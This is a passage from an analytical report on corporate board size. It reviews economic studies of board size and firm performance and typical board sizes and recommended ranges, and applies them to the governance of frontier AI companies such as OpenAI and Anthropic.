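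The company could instead let any one director impose a short pause. This would be fast, but larger boards would raise more false alarms. If each director independently has a 5% chance of seeing a danger that isn't there, the chance of an unnecessary pause is 23% with five directors and 54% with fifteen. Requiring two votes from a committee of three would cut that chance to under 1%. If each member recognises a real danger 80% of the time, and all three take part, the committee would still catch one 90% of the time.

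For overnight decisions, a committee of three with trained stand-ins could have the power to pause a release for a few days if two of its three members voted to do so. The full board would use those days to read the completed tests and question the staff. It could end the pause early or extend it by an ordinary majority, and the release would stay on hold until the board voted. A board of nine or eleven would not have to act overnight, but its members would have to be ready to meet within the week.

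## What studies find about board size and company performance

Since the 1990s, economists have compared the performance of companies with boards of different sizes. They usually measure performance by return on assets, a year's profit as a percentage of the company's assets, or by Tobin's Q, the company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets. Most researchers replace the replacement cost with the value of the assets in the company's accounts, so a Q of 1.35 means that investors value the company at 35% more than its recorded assets.

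### Large American companies

The finance professor David Yermack made the best-known comparison. *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors* (Yermack, 1994) covers 792 large US public companies from 1984 to 1991. After allowing for company size and industry, he found that Tobin's Q, a company's market value relative to the replacement cost of its assets, fell as boards grew from four directors to ten, then levelled off. Profitability and operating efficiency followed a similar pattern. *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (Yermack, 1996) covers 452 industrial companies over the same years. Larger boards again went with lower Q, even after he allowed for growth opportunities and insider share ownership.

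Yermack's working paper found that company value fell as boards grew towards ten directors and changed little above that. This does not fit the usual theory very well. Lipton and Lorsch expected trouble above ten directors, and Jensen above seven or eight. If they were right, a company's value should hold steady while its board is small and drop once the board becomes too large.

However, the evidence on the smallest boards is limited. *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms* (Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells, 1998) points out that few companies in Yermack's 1996 sample had fewer than six directors, and that Yermack found no consistent relationship below that size.

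Headlines about "small" boards can also mislead, because the boards may not be very small. In a comparison by the research firm GMI, companies with large boards underperformed their peers by 10.85 percentage points. But according to National Law Review's *smaller boards mean bigger results study finds*, the smallest boards in the comparison averaged 9.5 members and the largest averaged 14, so the result doesn't show that a company would benefit from cutting its board to five.

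### Small companies in Finland and Denmark

Eisenberg and colleagues studied much smaller boards. Their sample was 879 Finnish companies, most of them private, with accounts from 1992 to 1994. The median company had assets of about $800,000 and three directors. They compared each company's return on assets with the median for its industry and found that returns fell as boards grew from two members to six.

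The relationship was weak. The correlation between board size and the study's measure of profitability was −0.17, so board size alone accounts for about 3% of the differences in that measure between companies. Companies with larger boards also had lower operating margins, but in some versions of the analysis the difference could have been due to chance.

Managers often own companies this small, so a chief executive exploiting a passive board is an unlikely explanation. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that communication problems may begin on much smaller boards than others had thought. But it is hard to see why four people would have much more trouble communicating than three.

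Another proposed explanation is that larger boards may include more outsiders, who would prefer caution because their reputations suffer if the company fails but they gain little if it does well. An owner with most of their wealth in one company might also accept a lower average profit in return for less risk. If so, the lower profit results from running the company more safely and doesn't show that the board works badly.

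In *The causal effect of board size in the performance*, Bennedsen, Kongsted and Nielsen (2008) used the number of children a chief executive had to try to separate cause from correlation at almost 7,000 closely held Danish companies. Chief executives with more children tend to have larger boards, because relatives sit on them. If the number of children affects profits only through board size, comparing companies by the chief executive's family size shows how larger boards affect profits.

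The study found that larger boards slightly hurt performance, an effect that came from the minority of companies with six or more directors. An earlier version covering almost 6,000 companies (Bennedsen, Kongsted and Meisner Nielsen, 2007) found no harm at companies with three to six directors, and a clear loss in performance only at those with seven or more directors and simple operations.

Few other results cover the board sizes a young company might choose between. But the method measures the effect of adding the chief executive's relatives, who may be less able or less independent than directors recruited from outside. A large family could also affect a business in other ways, such as through quarrels over who will inherit it.

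### Companies that may gain from more directors

*Number of Directors and Financial Performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1999) found that companies with more directors performed better, in contrast to studies that find larger boards do worse. This meta-analysis pooled the results of earlier research, covering 131 samples with a combined size of 20,620.

Company size may explain part of the disagreement with Yermack. Successful companies grow, and bigger companies tend to have bigger boards, so board size and performance can rise together even if the extra directors contribute nothing. Yermack allowed for company size, while a meta-analysis that pools simple correlations may not. Alan Ellstrand, who worked on the 1999 meta-analysis, also worked on *A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance* (Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues, 2026). That paper starts from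 the premise that several meta-analyses and many other studies have yet to establish a systematic link between board characteristics and performance, and it looks at the intermediate steps through which boards may affect financial performance.

Another possibility is that the best size depends on the company. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, found that as boards grew, Q fell at simple companies, which need little outside advice, and rose at complex companies, which need more advice and tend to have larger boards. The number of outside directors accounted for both patterns. They showed that mixing the two kinds of company produced a U-shaped relationship between board size and Q, which could be misread as meaning that any company should have either a very small or a very large board.

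Loughran, McDonald and Yang found something similar in more recent data, with over 75,000 annual company records from 1995 to 2022. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025), they measured complexity by how often a company's annual report used any of 53 words, such as "lawsuit", "derivatives" and "segments". Larger boards went with lower Q on average, but with higher Q at companies whose reports suggested complicated accounting, hedging or organisation. At companies with complicated finances, larger boards went with lower Q. The researchers think this is because some kinds of complexity call for wide advice, while others call for a small group that can watch closely and keep secrets.

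These results could support either a larger or a smaller board for an AI company. OpenAI has a complicated organisation, which favours a larger board. But it has also fought major lawsuits, and companies whose reports contain a lot of legal language tend to have smaller boards. Counting words is also a rough way to measure what directors need to know, since a company could mention "litigation" many times because its lawyers are careful.

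Coles and colleagues also found some evidence that companies that spend heavily on research have higher Q when insiders hold a larger share of the seats. Frontier AI companies spend heavily on research, and their executives know things about the models that outsiders would find hard to learn. But Q measures the company's value to investors, and executives may add to it through their technical knowledge while still being unwilling to vote against the chief executive.

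### Why the correlations can mislead

Companies choose how many directors to have, and the choice may depend on how well they are doing or on something else that affects performance. Economists call this problem endogeneity. It is serious here because board size is far from random. *The Determinants of Board Structure* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2007) found that companies' characteristics explained as much as 45% of the variation in how they structured their boards.

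Financial trouble can lead a company to add directors. A business running out of money might recruit a restructuring specialist to its board, or give lenders seats in return for a rescue, as MPower Financing did. A researcher who compared companies at that moment would find that those with larger boards were doing worse, although the financial trouble came first.

Eisenberg and colleagues checked whether performance had affected board size at 423 of their Finnish companies by looking at results from two years earlier. Companies with poor returns had appointed and lost more directors than other companies, but their net change in board size was no different. The researchers concluded that board size probably affected performance and not the other way round. This check makes one kind of reverse causation less likely, but a third factor could still have affected both board size and performance.

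Hermalin and Weisbach point out that if large boards destroy value, it is puzzling that owners put up with them. Many companies may be making a mistake, in which case a limit on board size would help. Or something else, such as the nature of the business, may lead to both a large board and a low Q. A limit would then do nothing useful, and could take away directors that the company needs.

Success can also distort the comparison. Suppose a company has a spell of unusually high returns, grows, and adds two directors. Its returns then fall back towards their long-run average. That decline would have happened anyway, but a study that follows companies over time may attribute it to the larger board.

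Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, tested how much this matters, using 6,000 companies from 1991 to 2003. Boards did tend to grow after good performance, mainly because the company had grown. They then estimated the relationship between board size and return on assets in several ways. The table shows the change in return on assets that their results imply if a board grows from five directors to nine. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published figures.

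| Method | Change in return on assets | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compare companies with one another | −1.5 points | −2.1 to −1.0 |
| Follow each company over time | −1.5 points | −2.2 to −0.8 |
| Compare companies, allowing for past performance | −0.2 points | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Allow for past performance and lasting differences between companies | +1.1 points | −3.8 to +6.0 |

The apparent harm from larger boards almost disappears when the comparison accounts for a company's past performance. Wintoki and colleagues concluded that there is no causal relationship between a company's board structure and its current performance.

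That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. Their most complete method, in the last row, gives a range so wide that adding four directors could lower a company's return by almost four points or raise it by six. The third row is much more precise, but it may miss lasting harm. If a large board lowers a company's return by two points every year, last year's return already includes the loss, so comparing companies with equal past returns will leave much of it out of the estimate. The calculation also assumes that going from five directors to nine has the same effect as going from ten to eighteen, because the researchers used the logarithm of board size.

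Wintoki and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their preferred method. It uses a company's older figures to predict its present board, and the prediction weakens the further back the figures go. It also assumes that no unmeasured factor that changes over time affects both the board and performance, an assumption they consider unlikely to be strictly true. They call natural experiments, in which events outside a company's control change its board, the "gold standard".

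### A German law that made boards larger

German law provides an event of this kind. A large German company has a management board of executives, who run the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees them. Since 1976, the law has required at least 12 supervisory board members at companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, at least 16 at those with more than 10,000, and at least 20 at those with more than 20,000. Shareholders elect half the members and employees elect the other half.

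No other rule changes at 10,000 employees, so a company with 10,100 should be much like one with 9,900, except that it must have four more board seats. *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) uses this threshold to test whether larger boards cause worse performance. It covers companies with between 7,500 and 12,500 domestic employees from 1987 to 2016. Most companies below the threshold had exactly 12 supervisory directors and most above it had exactly 16, which suggests that many of the larger companies would have chosen fewer if the law had allowed it.

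The researchers used a regression discontinuity, a method that looked for a sudden change in performance at the line rather than the gradual change that might come with a growing workforce. Return on assets, measured two years later, dropped by two to three percentage points at the line, compared with an average of about 7%. Tobin's Q dropped by about 0.2, from an average of 1.35.

These losses are large for a fairly small difference in average board size. Many companies below the line had more directors than required, so boards averaged 13.8 members below it and 16.0 above. Adjusting for this, Jenter and colleagues estimated that having at least 16 directors lowers return on assets by five to six percentage points, but they advise caution because the sample is too small to support that figure well.

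Their other test compared 38 companies that had more than 10,000 employees in 1975 with 38 smaller ones, before and after the law took effect. The median board grew from 13 to 20 at the larger companies and from 9 to 12 at the smaller ones. Return on assets at the larger companies fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points relative to the smaller ones, and Q fell by 0.04 to 0.10. Few companies could have avoided the rule by shrinking, because the threshold did not appear in a draft until 1974 and German law made it hard to lay people off. However, the larger companies seem to have caught up in the third year, so some of the harm may have been temporary.

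Several checks support the idea that board size was responsible:

- At eight other points between 6,000 and 14,000 employees, where the law does not change, the researchers found no significant drop in return on assets. The largest was 0.9 points.
- Companies did not cluster just below 10,000 employees, as they might if managers were trying to avoid a larger board.
- Companies just above the line did not differ clearly from those just below it in size, debt or the other characteristics that the researchers could measure.

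The main weakness is the small samples. The result for 1987 to 2016 is based on only 67 companies and 454 annual records. When Jenter and colleagues followed individual companies as they crossed the threshold, return on assets fell by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, which could have been due to chance. When they left out companies that had recently crossed, the drop was larger, at 3.7 to 6.3 points. They take this to mean that large boards do lasting harm, and that the losses don't come only from the disruption of adding new members. A sceptic could reply that comparing a company with itself is the fairer test, and that unmeasured differences between the two groups of companies may explain part of the larger figure.

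It is not clear how the extra directors did harm. Companies above the line had lower profit margins than those below it, and their share prices did 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points worse around acquisition announcements. Their employees' wages were no higher, so the employee representatives do not seem to have used their extra seats to raise pay. New directors at companies that had just crossed the line were somewhat busier and had less executive experience than their colleagues, but these differences could have been due to chance.

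The study is the best evidence that a large board can cause worse results. It concerns companies whose boards were already large and that were required by law to add two shareholder representatives and two employees. That is quite different from choosing to add two cybersecurity experts to a board of seven.

### Are small boards readier to dismiss a chief executive?

Dismissing the chief executive is the clearest test of whether a board can act against management. Yermack's 1996 study found that chief executives were more likely to leave after poor results, and that this link was stronger at companies with fewer directors, so the threat of dismissal gave them a stronger incentive to perform. Hermalin and Weisbach describe a later study by Wu that found the same pattern. Yermack was still making the point in NYU Stern's *Prof. David Yermack on the connection between a company's success* (2014),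 which quoted a newspaper report that the threat of dismissal "declines significantly as boards grow in numbers".

This pattern fits Jensen's view that chief executives find large boards easier to control.

The German evidence does not support the idea that larger boards oversee chief executives less effectively. Jenter and colleagues found no sign that chief executives left less often at companies above the 10,000-employee line, or that their jobs depended less on the company's results. They also found no clear difference in executives' pay or in how closely it followed performance.

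But their test could easily have missed a real difference. In the narrower group of companies, they had 306 annual records with data on chief executives, who left in about 9% of them, so there were fewer than 30 departures to compare across companies above and below the threshold. The studies also cover boards of different sizes. If free-riding and poor communication already hamper a board of 12, expanding it to 16 may change little, while the difference between 6 and 12 could still be large.

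The American studies show a pattern that may not be causal. If independent directors prefer smaller boards, as Hermalin and Weisbach suspect, the directors' independence, rather than the size of the board, could explain why small boards dismiss failing chief executives. The German evidence avoids this problem because the law changed board size whether or not directors wanted it to, but it includes too few cases to settle whether size is the cause.

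Neither is strong evidence about a dismissal like Altman's in 2023. These studies measure whether chief executives lose their jobs after low profits or a falling share price, and researchers often cannot tell a dismissal from a voluntary retirement. OpenAI was commercially successful when its directors dismissed Altman, and they did so because they no longer trusted what he told them. A board that quickly dismisses a chief executive for losing money might still be slow to dismiss one who makes money but misleads it.

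### Larger boards and less variable results

For a company that could cause a disaster, the variability of performance matters as well as the average. *Board size and the variability of corporate performance* (Cheng, 2008) found that monthly share returns, yearly returns on assets and Tobin's Q all varied less at companies with larger boards. These companies also spent less on research and development, and made fewer acquisitions and restructurings. Cheng attributes this to larger boards needing more compromises to reach agreement, which makes their decisions less extreme.

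Steadier results can be worth a lower average. Suppose a company with a small board averages a 7% annual return on its assets, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results spread around the average) of six percentage points. A second company, with a large board, averages 5% with a standard deviation of four points. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance of losing more than 10% of assets in a year is about 1 in 430 for the first company and about 1 in 11,000 for the second. Someone who cared only about avoiding that loss would choose the company with the large board, even though it earns less on average.

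Cheng's finding does not apply directly to AI, because it concerns ordinary ups and downs in performance, which are weak evidence about rare disasters. Share returns also reflect only the losses that fall on the company's owners. If a model helped criminals attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company that built it.

A more basic difficulty arises when directors cannot agree. Most companies then carry on as before, without buying a rival or closing a factory, and their results stay steady. At an AI company, carrying on as before may mean that managers keep training and releasing more powerful models. A board that avoids extreme decisions would then also avoid the drastic step of stopping them. Cheng's result is more reassuring for a company whose managers need the board's approval before each release.

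The cause is uncertain here as well. Stable companies may prefer larger boards, and powerful chief executives could also be part of the explanation. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira found in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* that share returns vary more at companies whose chief executives hold more power, for instance because they founded the company or are the only insider on the board. If such executives also prefer small boards, their power may make results more variable, rather than the size of the board. A company with a dominant founder would then gain little stability by adding seats that the founder can fill.

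### What applies to an AI company

Few of these studies provide much evidence about expanding a board from five seats to nine, which a growing AI company might well consider.

| Study | Board sizes with most of the evidence | Limits for a move from five seats to nine |
|---|---|---|
| Yermack, 1994 | Four to ten, then level | Covers the right sizes, but is a correlation at large companies in the 1980s |
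| Eisenberg and colleagues | Two to six | Only 56 of 879 companies had seven or more directors |
| Bennedsen and colleagues | Three to six, with a minority above | Many of the extra directors were the chief executive's relatives |
| National Law Review, on GMI | Averages of 9.5 and 14 | Even the smallest boards were larger than nine on average |
| Jenter and colleagues | 12 and 16 | Concerns boards that were already large |

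The best causal evidence covers boards larger than most AI companies would consider, while the evidence on smaller boards is mostly about family businesses or only shows a correlation. Together, these studies give a company with nine directors some reason not to grow to sixteen but little reason to shrink to five.

The studies' reliance on financial measures is a bigger problem than the range of board sizes they cover. If a board delays a dangerous model, the company loses revenue at once, while the accident that the delay prevented never appears in its accounts. Such a study would count OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 as a small reduction in profit. A board that approved every release would look better, at least until something went wrong. For a PBC, whose directors must also weigh a public benefit, lower profits could mean that the board is doing its job.

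The German study has the same problem, since it measures profit rather than safety. It is still worth taking seriously because worse acquisitions and lower margins suggest poor oversight of the business, and a board that cannot control costs may also oversee safety poorly. Both tasks require directors to prepare, ask questions and disagree with managers. But this is an inference, and a board could be careless about costs and very careful about model releases, particularly if its members joined because they worry about AI.

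The studies also leave the risk of capture mostly untested. Evidence on dismissals is relevant to whether a chief executive can control the board, but not to whether an investor could win over directors one at a time or a faction could remove its opponents. None of the studies compared companies by how hard it was to assemble a majority. The argument that more seats protect against these kinds of capture still rests on a mathematical model, and low profits at companies with large boards do not refute it.

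There are too few frontier AI companies for a statistical study of their boards. Detailed records of particular decisions would be more useful, especially if they covered when directors first heard about a danger, whether managers or someone else told them, how long they took to act, and whether managers did what they asked. Those records could show a board stalling or giving way to its chief executive long before either affected profits.

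## How large boards are in practice, and what sizes are recommended

The boards of companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large listed US companies, have 10.6 directors on average, according to Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026). Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits directors, drew on the proxy statements that 488 of these companies filed for their shareholder meetings between May 2025 and April 2026.

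Smaller companies have slightly smaller boards. Boards in the S&P MidCap 400, an index of medium-sized companies, averaged 9.8 directors in 2025, according to Spencer Stuart (2025). The Russell 3000 covers almost the whole US stock market by value and includes many small companies. Its average was 9.2 in 2023, according to The Conference Board, a business research group.

Few boards are much larger or smaller than these averages. Spencer Stuart (2025) found that S&P 500 boards had six to eighteen directors, but 77% had nine to twelve. The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025) reports that more than half of Russell 3000 boards have eight to ten. In both indexes, boards with fewer than six or more than twelve directors are becoming rarer. Technology companies in the Russell 3000 average about eight directors, while banks and other financial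 companies average about ten.

### Two decades with little change

The average S&P 500 board had 10.7 directors in 2005, 10.8 in 2015 and 10.7 in 2025. Boards seem to have been larger before that, since a survey Lipton and Lorsch cited in 1992 found an average of twelve. If these figures are comparable, the average fell most of the way to the limit of ten that Lipton and Lorsch recommended, and had levelled off by 2005.

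The mix of directors changed more than their number. Independent directors rose from 78% of S&P 500 directors in 1998 to 86% in 2025, so companies mostly replaced insiders with independent directors rather than adding seats. At about two thirds of these companies, only one director is not independent. If that director is the chief executive, they need the support of five independent directors to win a vote on a board of eleven.

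The latest fall in average board size, from 10.7 to 10.6, probably reflects slow hiring. Spencer Stuart counted 418 departures in one year but only 364 new independent directors in the next, a gap of about one seat for every nine companies. The fall makes little difference to control, because boards of ten and eleven both need six votes for a majority.

Directors also turn over slowly. The average S&P 500 board gains about 0.7 new independent directors a year. At that rate, a chief executive who influenced every appointment on a board of eleven would need about seven years to bring in five independent directors, assuming none of them left. That is close to the 7.6 years that the average S&P 500 chief executive had been in the job in 2025.

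### Current boards at AI companies

The table shows how many directors each of the main AI companies has, and how many votes are needed to pass a decision under Delaware's default rule when every seat is filled and every director attends.

| Board | Date | Voting directors | Votes to carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | September 2026 | 11 | 6 |
| OpenAI Group | September 2026 | 9, plus 2 non-voting observers | 5 |
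| Anthropic | Autumn 2026 | 7 authorised seats | 4 |
| SpaceX | May 2026 | 9 | 5 |
| Alphabet | 2025 annual meeting | 10 | 6 |
| Microsoft | 2024 annual meeting | 12 | 7 |
| Meta | 2025 annual meeting | 15 | 8 |
| Amazon | 2025 annual meeting | 12 | 7 |
| Nvidia | 2025 annual meeting | 13 | 7 |

The figures for Anthropic and SpaceX come from their share offering filings. The figures for the five large technology companies are older, and those boards may have changed since. At the time, Microsoft and Nvidia each had only one director who was not independent. Seven of Alphabet's ten directors were independent, and the other three were its two founders and its chief executive.

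OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors: Altman and seven independent directors. All of them except Zico Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board as a voting director. If nobody has left, the Foundation has eleven directors and the Group has nine, plus Kolter and Christiano as observers.

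When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised that within a year a second Foundation director would give up their vote on the Group's board and become an observer. Christiano is the second observer, but he is a newcomer, so no director who already sat on both boards had to give up a vote.

Eleven people fill the twenty seats on the two boards. All nine of the Group's directors also sit on the Foundation's board, so anyone who wins over any six of them has a majority on both.

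Kolter and Christiano can still change the result of a close vote. Suppose the Group's board votes five to four to release a model. If the same nine people vote the same way on the Foundation's board, and Kolter and Christiano join the four opponents, the Foundation opposes the release six to five. If the Group had voted six to three, the two extra directors would have made no difference. Adding directors to the Foundation's board alone would make it a stronger check than adding the same number to both boards.

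If Altman is the only employee on the Group's board, eight directors can vote on dismissing him as chief executive. Under the reported two-thirds rule, three of his allies are still enough to block the dismissal.

Anthropic's board has seven seats, which is small for a company of its importance. That would be near the bottom of the range for S&P 500 companies, though not far below the average for technology companies in the Russell 3000. OpenAI Group and SpaceX each have nine directors, which is within the usual range for large companies. Changing one director's mind can matter more at Anthropic than at Microsoft, which has a larger board, but who appoints that director may matter even more.

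### Why large companies settle near this size

Committee work explains much of boards' size. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most listed companies to have an audit committee of at least three independent directors, and independent directors normally also decide executives' pay and nominate new directors. In the S&P 500, the audit, pay and nominating committees average 4.5, 4.2 and 4.3 members, so about nine independent directors have 13 places to fill.

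Smaller boards have fewer people to do the same work. The average S&P 500 board meets 7.1 times a year, its audit committee 8.1 times, its pay committee 5.6 and its nominating committee 4.7. If independent directors share the committee places equally, each has about 16 meetings a year. On a seven-person board with six independent directors and the same committee sizes, each would have about 20. Many directors also have other jobs or sit on other boards, so a company with a small board may struggle to recruit people who have enough time.

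Companies with varied businesses tend to need more kinds of knowledge. Boone, Field and colleagues (2007), in *The Determinants of Corporate Board Size and Composition*, followed about a thousand companies for up to ten years after they went public and found that boards grew as the companies became larger and more diversified. A chain of shops that adds an insurance business, for example, may want a director who understands insurance.

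Boone and colleagues also found that boards tended to be larger where managers had more opportunity to benefit themselves at the owners' expense, and smaller where the company was hard for outsiders to monitor. Extra directors are less useful if they cannot tell whether a research project is failing or just taking a long time.

The published version of Linck and colleagues' study (2008) reached similar conclusions from data on almost 7,000 companies between 1990 and 2004. Boards were generally larger at bigger companies and those with more debt or more lines of business. They were smaller at companies with strong growth prospects, heavy research spending or volatile share prices.

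Both studies show what companies choose, which may differ from what would work best. They also leave much of the variation between boards unexplained. Past mergers and the preferences of individual chief executives probably account for some of it.

Imitation may be another reason. Spencer Stuart and The Conference Board publish their figures partly so that companies can compare themselves with others, and a company with a typical number of directors seldom has to explain its choice. This could help explain why the average has barely changed in twenty years, even though companies' businesses have changed a great deal. But the average would also be stable if about eleven directors suited most large companies, so it can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

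### Which reasons apply to an AI company

A company such as Anthropic, which mainly develops and sells AI models, has less need for varied business knowledge on its board than SpaceX, which also launches rockets and runs a satellite network. Amazon and Microsoft have many lines of business, so their twelve-member boards are weak evidence of what a more specialised company needs.

Heavy research spending and rapid growth also predict a small board. The explanation given is that outsiders find such companies hard to monitor. For a frontier AI company, this might be a reason to recruit directors who can understand the research or to give them independent technical staff, but it would be a poor reason to monitor less.

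Boone et al. and Linck et al. studied how companies trade off costs and benefits to themselves, which leaves out danger to the public. A company might decide that a fourth safety expert on its board would cost shareholders more than they would gain, even if that director would prevent much larger losses to other people.

Other industries that can endanger outsiders tend to add committees more than seats. Spencer Stuart found that 88% of medium-sized energy companies have a committee for the environment, health or safety, compared with 10% of all companies in the MidCap index. Yet energy companies' boards in the Russell 3000 average only about nine directors. Nearly half of financial companies have a risk committee, which the law requires at large bank holding companies. These examples show that a board of ordinary size can provide specialised oversight, but they don't show whether that oversight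 works.

A safety committee adds to directors' workload. Suppose an AI company has the usual three committees, each with the S&P 500's average size and number of meetings, and a safety committee of four that meets monthly. If every director except the chief executive is independent, and the independent directors share the committee work equally, each would have about 28 meetings a year on a board of seven, 23 on a board of nine and 20 on a board of eleven.

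The company could reduce the burden without adding seats by limiting all four committees to three members. On a board of seven, this would cut each outside director's total to about 22 meetings, but it would also make each committee easier to win over.

The usual meeting schedule is also too slow for frontier AI. S&P 500 boards meet once every 51 days on average. OpenAI delayed the next version 52 days after its first finding about Astra's capabilities, so a board meeting at the average rate might have met once in that time. Extra directors would not have made the board meet more often, although they could have shared the work of a committee that did.

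Stock exchange rules affect these companies differently. SpaceX, as a controlled company, is exempt from most of the rules on independent directors, so it has less need to add them to fill committees. OpenAI is considering a stock market listing in 2027, and Dina links the appointment of Vélez and Vince to that possible listing. Both run large financial companies, which is useful experience for a company preparing to sell shares, but filling two seats for that purpose adds little to its knowledge of AI safety.

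OpenAI's board is also changing unusually fast. Three of the Foundation's eleven directors (27%) joined between July and September 2026, whereas new independent directors make up only about 7% of S&P 500 directors in a year. Adding directors this quickly can bring in missing expertise, as Christiano's appointment did, but it also meant that the new directors had to learn how the company works while it was making difficult decisions about Astra.

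### Recommended sizes

Most published recommendations set wide limits. In its 2025 US voting guidelines, Glass Lewis objects to boards with fewer than five directors or more than twenty, and it may advise shareholders to vote against the directors responsible for nominations. It argues that a board needs at least five people to bring enough different views and staff its main committees with independent directors. It expects directors on a board of more than twenty to hinder one another.

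The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, recommends five to fifteen directors except in unusual circumstances. It wants a board large enough to have the necessary expertise and independence but small enough to work efficiently. Spain's corporate governance code recommends the same range and says a board's size should help it work efficiently and encourage its members to take part.

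Other bodies do not recommend a specific number of directors. The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, said in its 2016 governance principles that larger boards often bring a broader mix of skills, while smaller ones may be more cohesive and act more quickly. It advised companies to consider their size, complexity and stage of development.

The UK Corporate Governance Code sets no numerical limit on board size, but its provisions imply a minimum. It recommends that larger companies have at least three independent non-executive directors on the audit committee, and that the board's chair not sit on it. A larger company with two executives on its board therefore needs at least six directors to follow the code, though it can depart from the code if it explains why.

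The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which evaluates charities for donors, sets a minimum of five voting directors. OpenAI's nonprofit fell short of that standard in late 2023, when its board had three people. The Foundation's current board has more than twice the minimum.

The recommended minimums rest mainly on practical arguments, such as that a board of three would have difficulty staffing separate committees. These arguments don't show that five directors are enough for an AI company, which may need an additional committee and directors who understand unusual risks.

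Research gives more support to the maximums, but not to their exact values. Jenter and colleagues' German results fit a limit of fifteen better than a limit of twenty, but they cannot show that the harm begins at sixteen. The Council's range and Spain's code both predate the study.

These ranges are also too wide to settle most disputes. Every S&P 500 board in 2025 had between six and eighteen directors, so none would have breached Glass Lewis's limits. Lipton and Lorsch's preference for eight or nine directors and Jensen's warning about going above seven or eight are more useful to a company choosing a board size. But they are based on boardroom experience and research on groups, and neither was written for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI.

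The Conference Board says companies are moving away from very small and very large boards towards a "sweet spot" for efficient governance. Its figures show that board sizes are converging, but they don't measure whether the boards that changed size made better decisions. In 2023 an executive at its data partner ESGAUGE suggested that companies consider modestly larger boards to balance a range of experience with efficient decisions. This advice is reasonable for a company that lacks a particular kind of expertise, but it is a weak argument for every company to add seats.

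Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), another firm that advises investors on voting, sets no ideal board size in its US policy. It supports proposals to fix the number of directors or set a range, and opposes letting management go outside that range without shareholders' approval. Such limits make it harder for directors to add seats during a fight for control, as Liquid Audio's did.

In Delaware, a company can get this protection by fixing the number in its charter, because changing it then requires a charter amendment, which stockholders normally have to approve. A fixed number would stop directors from creating seats for their allies, but it would also delay them if they urgently needed to add an expert. A narrow range, such as nine to eleven seats, would leave room for two such appointments. A charter limit offers little protection from a controlling stockholder, who could approve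 the amendment alone.

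## Who appoints and removes directors

A board's size doesn't determine who chooses its directors. OpenAI Group and SpaceX each have nine directors, but Elon Musk alone can replace most of SpaceX's board. Replacing most of OpenAI Group's board requires a vote of another board, which has eleven members. Anthropic has seven seats and divides the choice of directors between a trust and the company's founders.

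### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $2.01 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). People who bought them got little say over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the main document for the offering, describes five classes of common stock.

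| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share on general matters, including the election of three directors |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the same three directors |
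| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors, with a limit on one of them |

Anthropic's seven co-founders own Founder LLC. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Four founders can therefore direct the whole 50.1%, even if the other three and every public investor disagree. If no majority forms, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A votes. The Class F share's weight adjusts when Anthropic issues new stock, so the company can keep raising money without the founders losing control.

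Dario Amodei needs three other founders to win such a vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where power is concentrated in Musk. The difference will matter only if the founders disagree, and they have stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020. The two Amodeis hold two of the three seats that the Class F and Class A shares elect.

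The trust elects the other four directors, but apparently cannot fill all four seats by itself. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated rewrite of an Associated Press story, reports that the trust elects three directors outright and nominates a fourth. Nobody can appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* places Daniela Amodei on the committee. HeadTopics' account fits the registration statement, in which Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has authority over its four seats. In The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, also points to the committee's role in one of the four appointments and considers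 the trust's power diluted.

In a dispute between the trust and the founders, each side could therefore count on three directors at most, and the seventh would decide. Suppose the trustees wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. They would have to work through the board because, as NDTV Profit points out, they cannot dismiss him directly. They could replace any of their three directors who refused to support the dismissal, but they would still need a fourth vote. If the seventh director refused, the trustees could not remove that person unless the committee agreed.

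The founders could not win a vote with three directors either. The seventh director may be more independent than the other six, since neither side can dismiss them alone. But both sides have to accept a nominee first, which might favour someone neither expects to cause trouble.

### How many trustees it takes

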